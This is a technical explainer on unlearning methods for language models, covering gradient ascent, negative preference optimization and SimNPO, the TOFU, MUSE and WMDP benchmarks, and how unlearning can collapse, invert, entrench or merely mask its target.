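# How unlearning objectives for language models collapse, invert or hide what they target

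## What unlearning is and how it is measured

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses specified knowledge or behaviour without full retraining. The target, which is what the developer wants removed, may be one person's private details, the text of a novel, facts that would help someone build a weapon, or a habit such as giving dangerous medical advice. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces policy interest in the subject to about 2016 and the "right to be forgotten" in European privacy law. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, made unlearning harder because they memorise part of their training text and cost too much to retrain for every deletion request. The simplest unlearning methods run training in reverse on the unwanted text. Experiments have found that this can wreck the model, produce the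 opposite of the intended result, or hide the target in a way that a little further training undoes.

### Prediction, loss and the two-part objective

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write text, a program picks a next token using these probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probabilities also depend on the model's weights, usually billions of numbers, which training adjusts.

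The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. For a question $q$ with an answer of $T$ tokens $a_1, \dots, a_T$, the loss under weights $w$ is the average

$$\ell(w) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p_w(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}).$$

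The gradient of this loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A gradient step moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. Because many facts share the same weights, a step that changes the probability of one sentence also changes the probability of others, so unlearning normally has side effects.

An unlearning method usually works with two collections of text. The forget set holds the examples whose influence should go, and the retain set holds examples on which performance should stay the same. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, write the objective that many methods share as

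$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda L_{\text{retain}},$$

where training lowers $L$ and the number $\lambda$ sets how heavily the retain set counts. The retain loss is usually either the ordinary cross-entropy on retain examples or a penalty for drifting away from the original model's predictions. Methods differ mostly in the forget loss. Gradient ascent (GA), the oldest choice, simply puts a minus sign in front of the ordinary loss. Whatever the choice, the formula rewards any change of weights that lowers the forget loss, and losing the target is only one such change.

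### The retrained model as a standard

*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) lists three recurring reasons for wanting unlearning: privacy law, copyright, and the safety risk from hazardous knowledge. The privacy argument is based on Article 17 of the European Union's data protection regulation, which lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, although lawyers still dispute whether the article applies to the weights of a trained model. The safety argument is that a cleverly worded prompt can extract hazardous knowledge from a model that has only learned to refuse dangerous questions, but not from a model that lacks the knowledge. Some researchers also want to use unlearning to remove bad behaviour, such as cheating or giving harmful advice.

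Data deletion has a clear standard of success, which Yoon, Jun and No (2026) state formally in *Position*. Let $D$ be the training data and $F$ the forget set. The retrained reference model is the one the same training procedure produces on $D$ without $F$. Unlearning succeeds if the changed model is indistinguishable from this reference, or within a stated tolerance of it under a stated distance measure.

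This standard is stricter than it looks. Suppose a developer trains a model on mathematical reasoning traces taken without permission and must later unlearn them. Yoon and colleagues argue that the model must do more than fail on the same problems. If the traces made it better at mathematics in general, and the reference model lacks that improvement, unlearning must remove the improvement too. The standard can also be more lenient than a client expects. If the same fact appears elsewhere in the authorised data, the reference model will still state it, and so should the unlearned model.

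When the target is a capability or a behaviour, nobody can say which data to leave out. Bogen and colleagues give the example of an image model that should no longer draw Spider-Man. A developer could retrain it without any copyrighted pictures of the character and still leave in photographs of people dressed as him for Halloween. Also removing comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would cut far too much. Yoon and colleagues raise the same difficulty about help with bomb-making, where the target could be only step-by-step instructions or could also include the relevant chemistry. Even a perfect filter might produce the wrong model. *ConceptGuard* (2026) points out that filtering out a concept with both harmful and harmless uses removes the harmless ones too.

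Yoon and colleagues conclude that the word "unlearning" should cover only data deletion, though they accept qualified terms such as "behaviour unlearning" if these are tied to explicit guarantees. Most researchers also use the word for removing behaviours. They then need a substitute for the missing reference. For multiple-choice questions it is often random guessing, as *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) suggests. If researchers know when the unwanted behaviour entered the model, they can use a copy saved just before that point. Both substitutes are imperfect. For example, random guessing on multiple-choice questions is little guide to how a model ignorant of the topic would write an essay about it.

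### Three test beds

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) combines the three most used benchmarks, TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, in one software framework. The benchmarks define the target differently, and only TOFU and MUSE have a retrained reference model.

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each, 4,000 in all. Because the authors are fictional, no model's original training data could have included them. The researchers first fine-tune a model, which means training it briefly on these pairs, and then use an unlearning method to remove 1, 5 or 10% of the authors (2, 10 or 20 authors, or 40, 200 or 400 questions). Because fine-tuning is short, it is practical to train the reference model too, which is the same base model fine-tuned only on the authors it should keep.

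Their central measure is the truth ratio. For each question GPT-4 supplied a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the right answer and five wrong answers $\hat a_1, \dots, \hat a_5$ in the same style. If the right answer is that an author writes historical fiction, a wrong one might name romance. The ratio compares their probabilities, with an exponent that stops long answers from being penalised for their length:

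$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} P(\hat a_k \mid q)^{1/|\hat a_k|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

The ratio is well below 1 when a model gives the correct answer a much higher probability than the wrong ones. It should be near 1 when the model doesn't distinguish between them, and it is far above 1 when the model gives wrong answers a much higher probability. Some later papers invert the scale, so readers need to check its direction before comparing results.

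Forget quality summarizes these ratios in one number. It is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the unlearned model's and the reference model's truth ratios over the whole forget set. A high value means that the test detects no difference between the two models, and a low one means that it does. When Maini and colleagues compared the reference with a model trained on all the authors, the p-value was about $2 \times 10^{-19}$. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) treats anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. That is a generous reading, since failing to detect a difference doesn't establish that there is none, and a gap that would be obvious over 400 questions can easily go undetected over 40.

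Model utility measures the other half of the objective. It combines three measures on each of three sets of questions, which cover the retained authors, real authors and general world facts. The measures are the probability of the right answer, a rescaled truth ratio, and ROUGE-L recall, which is roughly the share of the reference answer's words that the model reproduces in order. Maini and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the nine numbers, which a single low score can reduce sharply. Eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.80 but a harmonic mean of 0.08. *TULIP* (2026) instead reports plain average ROUGE-L recall as model utility.

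In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on real text, either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. For the books, the retain set was articles about the series from a fan encyclopedia. They check for verbatim copying, knowledge of the contents, loss of utility, and how well a method copes with large forget sets and repeated requests. Their sixth criterion is privacy leakage, which is whether an outsider can work out that a passage was once in the training data. Text that a model has trained on tends to have a low loss, so a low loss can reveal that the passage was in the training data. An abnormally high loss reveals this just as well, because text that the model has never seen has an ordinary loss. Lee and colleagues call these failures under-unlearning and over-unlearning, and only one of the eight methods they tested avoided severe leakage.

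WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, targets a capability. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) assembled four-option questions on knowledge close to what is dangerous, and screened out sensitive material before publishing. The current version has 3,668 questions, of which 1,273 cover biosecurity, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. Unlearning experiments mostly use the biosecurity and cybersecurity questions. Before unlearning, the small open model Zephyr-7B answered 65.5% of the biosecurity questions and 42.9% of the cybersecurity questions correctly. Guessing gives 25%, so a method can lower the cybersecurity score by less than 18 points before it reaches chance. General ability can be measured separately with MMLU, a broad exam, and MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

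How much a result shows depends partly on the test bed. TOFU and MUSE remove knowledge that researchers have only recently trained into the model, and Ren and colleagues warn that such knowledge may be easier to separate from the rest than what a model learned in its original training. The newly added knowledge may also fade under any further training, even training that isn't aimed at unlearning. WMDP avoids both problems but has no reference model.

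### Removal, suppression and four kinds of failure

A model can stop producing a piece of information either because the information is gone from its weights (removal) or because something keeps it out of the output (suppression). Suppression may be enough for a publisher who objects to a chatbot reciting a novel, but it is a poor defence when anyone can download the weights and train them further. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field up to mid-2026 and found no family of methods that matched a retrained model.

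Suppose a model has learned about an invented novelist from one sentence, "Odile Brandvik grew up in Trieste". A developer wants to remove that fact, so they train the model to assign the sentence a low probability. If asked where Brandvik grew up, a model that had never been trained on the sentence would give a fluent guess, which might be any of a dozen European cities.

In *collapse*, the update damages general ability or coherent output. The model repeats a single word when asked where Brandvik grew up, and also when asked for the capital of France. In *inversion*, the training overshoots. The model always ranks Trieste last by a wide margin when offered Trieste, Oslo, Lima and Cairo, which still reveals the answer. When the target is a behaviour, inversion means that the training makes the opposite of the intended behaviour more likely. *Entrenchment* leaves the target as strong as before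 or stronger. The exact sentence becomes improbable, but "Trieste was her childhood home" gains more probability than that sentence loses, and the model names the city more often than before. In *masking*, the model answers ordinary questions with a wrong city or "I don't know", but the right answer returns after brief training on other facts about Brandvik.

Suppose the developer measures only the probability of the original sentence. It is close to zero in all four cases. The model that had never been trained on text about Brandvik would probably score higher, because most of the sentence is easy to predict and only the last word is a guess. Similarly, TOFU reports that the base model Llama-2-7B had a ROUGE score of 0.36 on questions about the invented authors before any fine-tuning on them, and 0.98 afterwards. A method that drives the score to zero therefore pushes it well below that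 of a model that never learned the material.

*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of how little such scores distinguish. After gradient ascent on TOFU, one model answered a question about an author's parents by repeating the word "always", and its probability, ROUGE and truth-ratio scores were all 0.00, on a scale where lower means more forgotten. Another model, after a gentler method, had a probability of 0.06 and a ROUGE score of 0.20 on a question about the language in which an author writes, although it correctly replied that she mainly writes in English.

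Dorna and colleagues measured the problem on a larger scale. They trained 30 models that had seen the target facts in some form and 30 that had not, then tested how well ROUGE separated the two groups. It scored 0.79, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) compared whole output distributions and found that many methods with near-perfect conventional scores had left the model further from the reference model than it was before unlearning.

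Forget quality is a better measure than a raw score because it penalises a model for deviating from the reference in either direction, but it still depends on ordinary questions. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) found that adversarial prompting could still recover most of the targeted facts after unlearning with several methods whose forget quality was above 0.91.

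Telling the four outcomes apart therefore takes additional measurements. Questions on unrelated subjects expose collapse, the full ranking of the options exposes inversion, and rephrased questions expose entrenchment. For masking, researchers use a relearning test, in which they train the unlearned model further on a little data and measure how much of the target returns. Because any model can learn facts from new training text, the test needs a control model that never had the target. If the unlearned model recovers the target faster than the control learns it, that is evidence of masking.

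## Gradient ascent on the unwanted text

Gradient ascent negates the ordinary loss, so each step raises the loss on the forget set. It has no retain term, but a common variant, gradient difference, adds the ordinary loss on the retain set.

Gradient ascent assumes that because training lowered the loss on the unwanted text, raising it again should return the model to roughly where it would have been without that text. Jang and colleagues used ascent on language models in 2022, in work on privacy risks, and *Negative Preference Optimization* lists several other early methods that did the same. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, applied it to harmful answers, copyrighted text and false statements, and gave three reasons for choosing it. First, ascent needs only examples of what the model should not write, which are cheaper to collect than good answers written by people.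 Second, it takes about as much compute as light fine-tuning, whereas methods that use second derivatives of the loss take too much for large models. Third, they expected a large model to have enough capacity to tolerate an operation that would disrupt a small one. Later experiments have undermined the third reason most.

Yao and colleagues accepted whitespace or random characters as a good response to a harmful question, because bad examples alone don't show what a good answer looks like. They did not try to match a retrained reference model, so gradient ascent can meet their standard and still fail badly at deleting data.

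### A loss with no upper limit

Gradient ascent raises the cross-entropy loss on the unwanted text. That loss grows without limit as a token's probability approaches zero (it is 13.8 at one in a million), so training has no natural stopping point. Ordinary training lowers the loss, which can't fall below zero, and its steps shrink as predictions improve. Ascent instead pushes hardest on text that the model has already stopped predicting. The push on a token's score has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability, so it is 0.1 when the model gives the token a 90% chance and 0.99 when the model gives it a 1% chance.

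*Negative Preference Optimization* proves a version of this for a simple logistic classifier. Under gradient ascent, the distance between the current and starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps. The proof assumes that the model has at least as many weights as forget examples, and that those examples are nearly unrelated to one another. Under the same assumptions, the distance grows only logarithmically for negative preference optimization (NPO), whose push weakens as the model moves away from its starting point.

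A high loss on the forget set is also a poor sign that unlearning has worked. Yao and colleagues applied gradient ascent to harmful answers in OPT-1.3B, a small open model. After about 200 batches the loss had passed 60, equivalent to a probability of about $10^{-26}$ for a single token, but the model still gave harmful answers in recognisable English. It stopped only after about 1,000 batches, when it answered harmful prompts with only whitespace. By then it also answered ordinary questions with nonsense.

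### Where the probability goes

The loss measures only the probability of the forget text, but probabilities must add up to 1, so whatever the target loses goes elsewhere. The softmax function, which is the last stage of a language model, determines where. The network first gives each option $i$ a raw score $z_i$, called a logit, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

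Let $y$ be the target option, and let $e_y$ be a list of zeros with a 1 in the target's place. The gradient of the loss $-\log p_y$ with respect to the scores is $p - e_y$. Ordinary training subtracts a multiple of this gradient and ascent adds it:

$$z_{\text{new}} = z + \eta\,(p - e_y),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The target's score falls by $\eta(1-p_y)$. Every other score rises by $\eta p_i$, in proportion to the probability that the option already has.

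Suppose four options have probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, the fourth is the target, and $\eta = 1$. The last column of the table gives the result of deleting the target and rescaling the rest.

| Option | Before | Change in score | After one step | Target deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | +0.60 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +0.25 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
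| 4 (target) | 0.05 | −0.95 | 0.01 | 0 |

The target's probability falls by about 0.04, while the leading option's rises by 0.11. The remaining 0.07 or so comes from options 2 and 3, whose scores rise less than the leading option's. After two more steps, the leading option's probability is about 0.90.

This can entrench a behaviour. Suppose option 4 is the exact wording in the forget set and option 1 is a paraphrase of it. The step raises the probability that the model shows the behaviour from 0.65 to 0.72, even though the forget loss improves because the listed wording has become much rarer.

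Memorised text, by contrast, usually starts as the most likely option. If option 1 is the target in the same example, the first step gives (0.45, 0.36, 0.12, 0.06), and every other option gains. But ascent continues after the target stops being the most likely option. After three steps the probabilities are (0.10, 0.71, 0.13, 0.05), so option 2 now leads, and options 3 and 4 have begun to fall. The model's output then depends largely on the option that was originally second most likely, which might be a harmless guess or a paraphrase of the target.

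Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They prove that an ascent step always lowers the target's probability and always raises that of the most likely other option. Other likely options also tend to gain probability, while unlikely ones tend to lose it. The effect tends to be stronger when the distribution is already concentrated on a few options or the target is already improbable. A language model's distribution is concentrated at most positions in a text, since only a few of its tens of thousands of tokens are plausible continuations, and prolonged ascent makes the target improbable.

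The proof treats the network's internal features as fixed and updates only the final layer that turns them into scores. Ren and Sutherland first checked it on a small classifier with 50 options. When all the options started at a probability of about 0.02, pushing one down spread its lost probability evenly over the others. They then used a distribution with several peaks and pushed down an option whose probability was only about 0.00001. The highest peak rose sharply and every other option fell, including some that had been fairly likely.

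Their experiments on open language models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion weights used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to raise the likelihood of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. In one run, the log-likelihood of almost every tracked answer fell, including the preferred answers. The exception was the sequence formed by taking the model's top choice at each position, whose log-likelihood rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs (passes through the data). For comparison, ordinary training raised the log-likelihood of the answers it trained on from −130 to −90.

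DPO also pushes up the probability of preferred answers, so these runs are not a pure test of ascent, but a further experiment supports the explanation. Ren and Sutherland first trained a model on both the preferred and the rejected answers, so that the later downward push would apply to text the model was already likely to produce. This weakened the squeezing, as the theory predicts. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to those of the standard version in 69% of comparisons, and Claude did in 60%. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) attributes the squeezing to badly applied gradient ascent, whichever training method contains it.

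### Collapse in experiments

Squeezing acts on one prediction at a time, but predictions share weights, so a push that never weakens also damages text that nobody wanted to change. *Negative Preference Optimization* tracks this step by step on TOFU, using Llama-2-7B-chat and averaging over five runs. When the task was to forget two of the 200 authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step and then fell steeply. With 10 or 20 authors to forget, it rose briefly, never reached the 0.05 threshold, and dropped to a tiny fraction. In the 10-author task, model utility quickly fell to zero and the answers turned into gibberish.

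The early peak occurs because the original model assigns too much probability to the forget set and the collapsed model assigns far too little. As training moves the model from one state to the other, it passes a point where its truth ratios roughly resemble those of the retrained reference model, but nothing in the objective keeps it there.

Real deletion requests arrive one after another, so the damage can build up. In *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models on ten books from Project Gutenberg and then unlearned the books one at a time. At each stage they gave the model 100 tokens from a book and compared its continuation with the book's actual text. They measured general ability with MMLU and MT-Bench. They ran all ten removals on Llama-3.1-8B but stopped at six on Mistral-7B, because many methods had collapsed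 by then.

Ascent and gradient difference both caused sudden, large losses of general ability at later stages. On Mistral-7B they also produced the lowest overlap with the books being removed, so they would rank best on a copyright measure alone, but the models had also lost much of their knowledge of books they were supposed to keep. Gradient difference had collapsed on this model after the fourth book. Each removal starts from the weights left by the last one, so a method's damage may be tolerable after one request but not after five. Dou and colleagues also found that, with every unlearning method they tested, text from books removed earlier could reappear at later stages.

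### Why ascent does not reverse learning

Shankar and colleagues argue that gradient ascent does not reverse training. During training, the forget examples affected the weights through many small steps, each computed from the weights at that moment and interleaved with steps for other data. Ascent starts from the final weights and uses only the forget examples, so it cannot retrace those steps. Maximizing the loss is also the wrong goal, because a reference model retrained without the forget set has only an ordinary loss on it.

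Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, make this precise for a forget set $F$ chosen at random from the training data. The reference model has never seen these examples, so for that model they are no different from test examples. Its accuracy on them, $\text{Acc}_F$, should therefore be close to its test accuracy, $\text{Acc}_T$:

$$P\big(|\text{Acc}_T - \text{Acc}_F| \ge \epsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2|F|\epsilon^2}.$$

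With 1,000 forgotten images, the chance that the reference model's accuracy on them differs from its test accuracy by five percentage points or more is at most about 1.3%. If it classifies 90% of test images correctly, it will almost certainly classify 85 to 95% of the forgotten images correctly too. A method that drives accuracy on the forgotten images towards zero therefore moves the model away from the reference model.

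The bound assumes that the forget examples are independent draws from the same population as the test data. TOFU's fictional authors don't fit this assumption, since a model that has never read about them will fail on questions about them. However, the sentences about them share grammar, format and common words with everything else the model has learned, and gradient ascent makes the model less likely to produce those as well as the facts.

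Mavrothalassitis and colleagues then study forget sets that are not random but still overlap with the retain set. They use a form of logistic regression with an exponential loss, which is easier to analyse, and a penalty of strength $\mu$ on large weights. The examples fall into groups that share no features with one another, and within a group every example pulls the same weight $w$ in the same direction. Training settles where

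$$w e^{w} = \frac{s}{\mu}.$$

For the original model, $s$ is the group's share of all the training data, and for the retrained model it is the group's share of the retain set. Gradient difference with equal weight on both sets makes $s$ the group's share of the retain set minus its share of the forget set.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 examples must be forgotten, and one group contains 90 retain examples and 9 forget examples. The three values of $s$ are then 0.099, 0.100 and 0.010. With $\mu = 0.01$, the original weight is 1.74, and retraining would raise it by less than 0.01. Gradient difference cuts it to 0.57 because the forget examples resemble the retain examples, so raising the loss on them also cancels most of what the model learned from the retain examples.

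In this example the first step goes in the wrong direction, and doing nothing would be better. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that this happens over a range of group sizes. If a group makes up a larger share of the forget set than of the retain set, ascent starts in the right direction but then goes too far. Any weight it settles on is zero or negative, which also wipes out the group's retained knowledge.

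These are very simple models, and Mavrothalassitis and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs do not rule out a more complex model or method avoiding the problem. They also tested image classifiers, comparing 100 unlearned networks with 100 retrained ones on each task. In most runs, gradient ascent and gradient difference either barely changed the original network or broke it. For one forget set, however, some gradient difference runs brought the network closer to the retrained ones without breaking it, but they used about a quarter of the computation of full retraining to remove 0.2% of the data.

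Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They write gradient difference as minimising $R - \rho F$, where $R$ is the retain loss with a penalty on large weights, $F$ is here the loss on the forget examples, and $\rho$ is the strength of the ascent. When $\rho = 0$, the minimum is exactly the retrained model, and turning the ascent on generally moves it away. For linear regression they calculate how far. With a single forget example, their formula implies that an error of $e$ in the retrained model becomes

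$$\frac{e}{1-\rho k},$$

where $k$ measures how distinctive the example is compared with the retain data. If $k = 0.5$, then $\rho = 1$ doubles the error and $\rho = 1.8$ multiplies it by ten. At $\rho = 2$ the objective no longer has a minimum. The same strength of ascent can therefore be harmless for one forget set and ruinous for another.

Zhao and colleagues also trained small networks to forget one class of handwritten digits. They tuned several methods until each had the same forget loss as the retrained model. The networks' predictions on the forgotten digits still differed greatly from one another and from those of the retrained model.

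### Early stopping, retain data and penalties

The most common fix is to stop training before it damages the model. On TOFU, researchers can find the sixth step because they have a reference model to compare against. A developer with a real deletion request has none, and *Negative Preference Optimization* found no pattern in the best stopping time across tasks. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues warn that early stopping can mislead researchers too. When they removed ten random images, some runs appeared to work, but only with a learning rate and stopping point chosen after seeing the results. No stopping point helps when the first step already goes the wrong way. Yao and colleagues had the opposite difficulty with harmful answers. Stopping once the loss had shot up left the behaviour in place, so they had to continue for three to five times as many batches.

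*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) keeps gradient ascent but slows the divergence by taking smaller steps on the forget set than on the retain set. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues point out that this amounts to giving the forget set less weight in the objective, and that for any fixed ratio of step sizes they can construct a forget set that brings the failure back.

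A retain loss trains the model to stay useful, but only on text like the retain set. In the two-author TOFU task, ascent with a retain loss peaked at the sixth step and then declined, just as plain ascent did. The format of the retain data also matters. Yao and colleagues found that if the forget set is questions and answers and the retain set is ordinary prose, the model can learn to produce nonsense whenever it sees a question, which satisfies both losses without removing the concept.

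Further training on the retain set cannot always repair the damage. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues built a small example with 14 data points, two of which had to be forgotten. Two retained points sat at the same positions as those two, so ascent on one pair cancelled training on the other. Gradient difference then settled on a boundary that classified 10 of the 12 retained points correctly, whereas retraining gets 11. That boundary is a local minimum of the retain loss, where any small change increases the loss, so ordinary training stays there.

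The other common retain term penalises drift from the original model's predictions, usually measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they separate. Yao and colleagues found that this preserved ordinary behaviour better than a plain retain loss. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the first Harry Potter book and then applied ascent with the penalty. The share of prompts that drew out text close to the original fell from 81% to zero, while a quality score for ordinary completions stayed at −4.66 to two decimal places. When prompted with the book, however, the model mostly repeated a single character. That satisfies a publisher, but a model never trained on the book would not behave this way. On harmful questions, the same combination did more damage to ordinary answers, lowering their quality score from −3.34 to −4.25. Ascent with the KL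 penalty also failed on TOFU, where forget quality stayed below 0.05 in the 10-author and 20-author tasks.

Dropping the ascent term and training on the retain set alone can leave a large network able to reproduce the target text. In linear regression this method gives exactly the right answer, because the retain loss has a single minimum. In a large network the retain loss has many minima, and training starts near one where the model can still produce the target. When Yao and colleagues fine-tuned their Harry Potter model on other books without any ascent, it still reproduced the text in 81% of attempts.

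## Negative preference optimization on fictional biographies

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is designed to avoid the collapse that gradient ascent causes. Its updates shrink as the target becomes less likely. It adapts the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers.

### A loss with only the rejected answer

Each DPO example is a question $q$ with a preferred answer $a^+$ and a rejected answer $a^-$. Let $\pi_\theta(a \mid q)$ be the probability that the model in training gives to a whole answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid q)$ the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model. Papers on NPO call this copy the reference model, but it is the model before unlearning, not the retrained reference model. The DPO loss for one pair is

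$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+ \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+ \mid q)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^- \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^- \mid q)}\right),$$

where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ and $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer chooses.

A forget set contains only answers to reject. *Negative Preference Optimization* therefore deletes the term for the preferred answer and doubles the rest. If $u = \pi_\theta(a \mid q)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid q)$ for an answer in the forget set, the loss becomes

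$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(-\beta\log u) = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+u^{\beta}\right).$$

Unlike the gradient ascent loss, this can't fall below zero. The derivative of $L_{\text{NPO}}$ with respect to $\log u$ is $2u^\beta/(1+u^\beta)$. Since $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is fixed, the gradient is

$$\nabla L_{\text{NPO}} = W\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a \mid q), \qquad W=\frac{2\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}.$$

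The factor after $W$ is the gradient that ascent uses, so for any one example, NPO updates the weights in the same direction as ascent and only scales the update by $W$. At the start of training the two models are identical, so $W = 1$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, both powers approach 1, so $W$ approaches 1 throughout training and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

The table gives $W$ as an answer becomes less likely. The second column spreads the fall evenly over an answer of 50 tokens.

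| Answer's probability relative to the start | Each token's probability relative to the start | $W$ at $\beta=0.1$ | $W$ at $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $10^{-2}$ | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.00002 |
| $10^{-20}$ | 0.40 | 0.02 | $2\times10^{-20}$ |

With $\beta = 0.1$, negative preference optimization almost stops pushing an answer's probability down once it has fallen by a factor of $10^{20}$. In a 50-token answer, each token still has about 40% of its former probability if the fall is spread evenly. The loss is the same whether the fall comes from the one or two tokens that carry the fact or from the ordinary words around them.

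The fading weight explains why NPO diverges more slowly. Suppose a full-strength step lowers the logarithm of an answer's probability by 1. After 100 steps, gradient ascent has lowered it by 100 and NPO with $\beta=0.1$ by about 29. After 10,000 steps, gradient ascent has lowered it by 10,000 and NPO by about 76. NPO's drop grows logarithmically, as in the proof for the logistic classifier, though that proof does not cover language models. The drop has no limit, because the loss reaches zero only when the answer's probability does.

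### Results on the invented authors

*Negative Preference Optimization* reports tests on TOFU with Llama-2-7B-chat, using NPO alone, with a retain loss, and with a penalty for drifting from the original predictions on the retain set. With two authors to forget, all three versions reached near-perfect forget quality and kept competitive model utility. With ten authors, only the NPO versions passed the 0.05 threshold for forget quality. With 20, only NPO with a retain loss both passed it and kept most of the model's utility.

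These comparisons take each method at the epoch where its forget quality peaked, which hides the later collapse of gradient ascent. NPO's scores levelled off after several epochs and stayed there. When asked about a forgotten author, the model trained with NPO and a retain loss wrote a fluent sentence in the usual format but with the wrong details, roughly as a retrained model would. Models trained to prefer "I don't know" tended to give that answer to commonsense questions as well.

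In the 20-author task, raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 unexpectedly improved forget quality as well as utility, though a weight of 5 lowered forget quality again. The researchers conjecture that the retain loss preserves sentence structure, so that NPO acts on the facts.

NPO still passed the threshold and kept utility above 0.55 when the model had to forget half the authors, with a retain weight of 5, and 90% of them, with a retain weight of 12. But the researchers computed forget quality for these larger tasks from questions about the same 20 authors as before, so the score doesn't cover most of what the model was supposed to forget.

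Later results for NPO vary widely. Gupta and colleagues obtained a forget quality of 0.92 to 0.97 on all three standard TOFU tasks, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports only 0.003 for NPO with a retain loss on the two-author task, using Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.007 for plain gradient ascent. The NPO model in that paper still had a ROUGE-L score of 0.50 on the forget set, against 0.41 for the retrained model, which suggests that training was too weak or too short.

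Pang and colleagues also list results on the BBC news articles in MUSE, where NPO without a retain loss did collapse. It scored zero on knowledge of the retained articles, as did gradient ascent. Adding a retain loss raised that score to 40.5, compared with 55.2 before unlearning. But the model then scored 54.6 on knowledge of the articles it was meant to forget, compared with 63.9 for the original model and 33.1 for the retrained one. Its verbatim recall of those articles fell to 1.2, far below the retrained model's 20.8, so it had stopped reciting them but could still answer many questions about them.

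### SimNPO and label-smoothed ascent

Because $W$ starts at 1 for every example, NPO's first steps are the same as gradient ascent's. NPO also measures progress only against the starting model, so the probability of a barely known answer must fall by the same factor as that of a memorised one before $W$ shrinks. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) call this reference model bias in *Simplicity Prevails* and argue that it wastes effort on easy examples and leaves too little for hard ones.

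Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the starting model and divides the log-probability by the answer's length $|a|$:

$$L_{\text{SimNPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|a|}\log\pi_\theta(a \mid q)-\gamma\right).$$

When the margin $\gamma$ is zero, as it often is in practice, the gradient is the ascent gradient divided by $|a|$ and multiplied by $2\bar p^{\beta}/(1+\bar p^{\beta})$, where $\bar p$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. With $\beta=1$, this multiplier is 0.95 for an answer whose tokens average 0.9, and 0.18 for one whose tokens average 0.1. The objective therefore gives well-memorised answers more weight from the first step.

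On the ten-author task, Fan and colleagues found that SimNPO had better forget quality than NPO and came closer to the retrained model on strongly memorised answers. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that, without the starting model, nothing in SimNPO's loss limits how far the model drifts, and that utility dropped sharply even with a retain loss. There is little sign of this on TOFU, where Gupta and colleagues measured utility of 0.48 to 0.53 for SimNPO across the three tasks and 0.49 to 0.50 for NPO.

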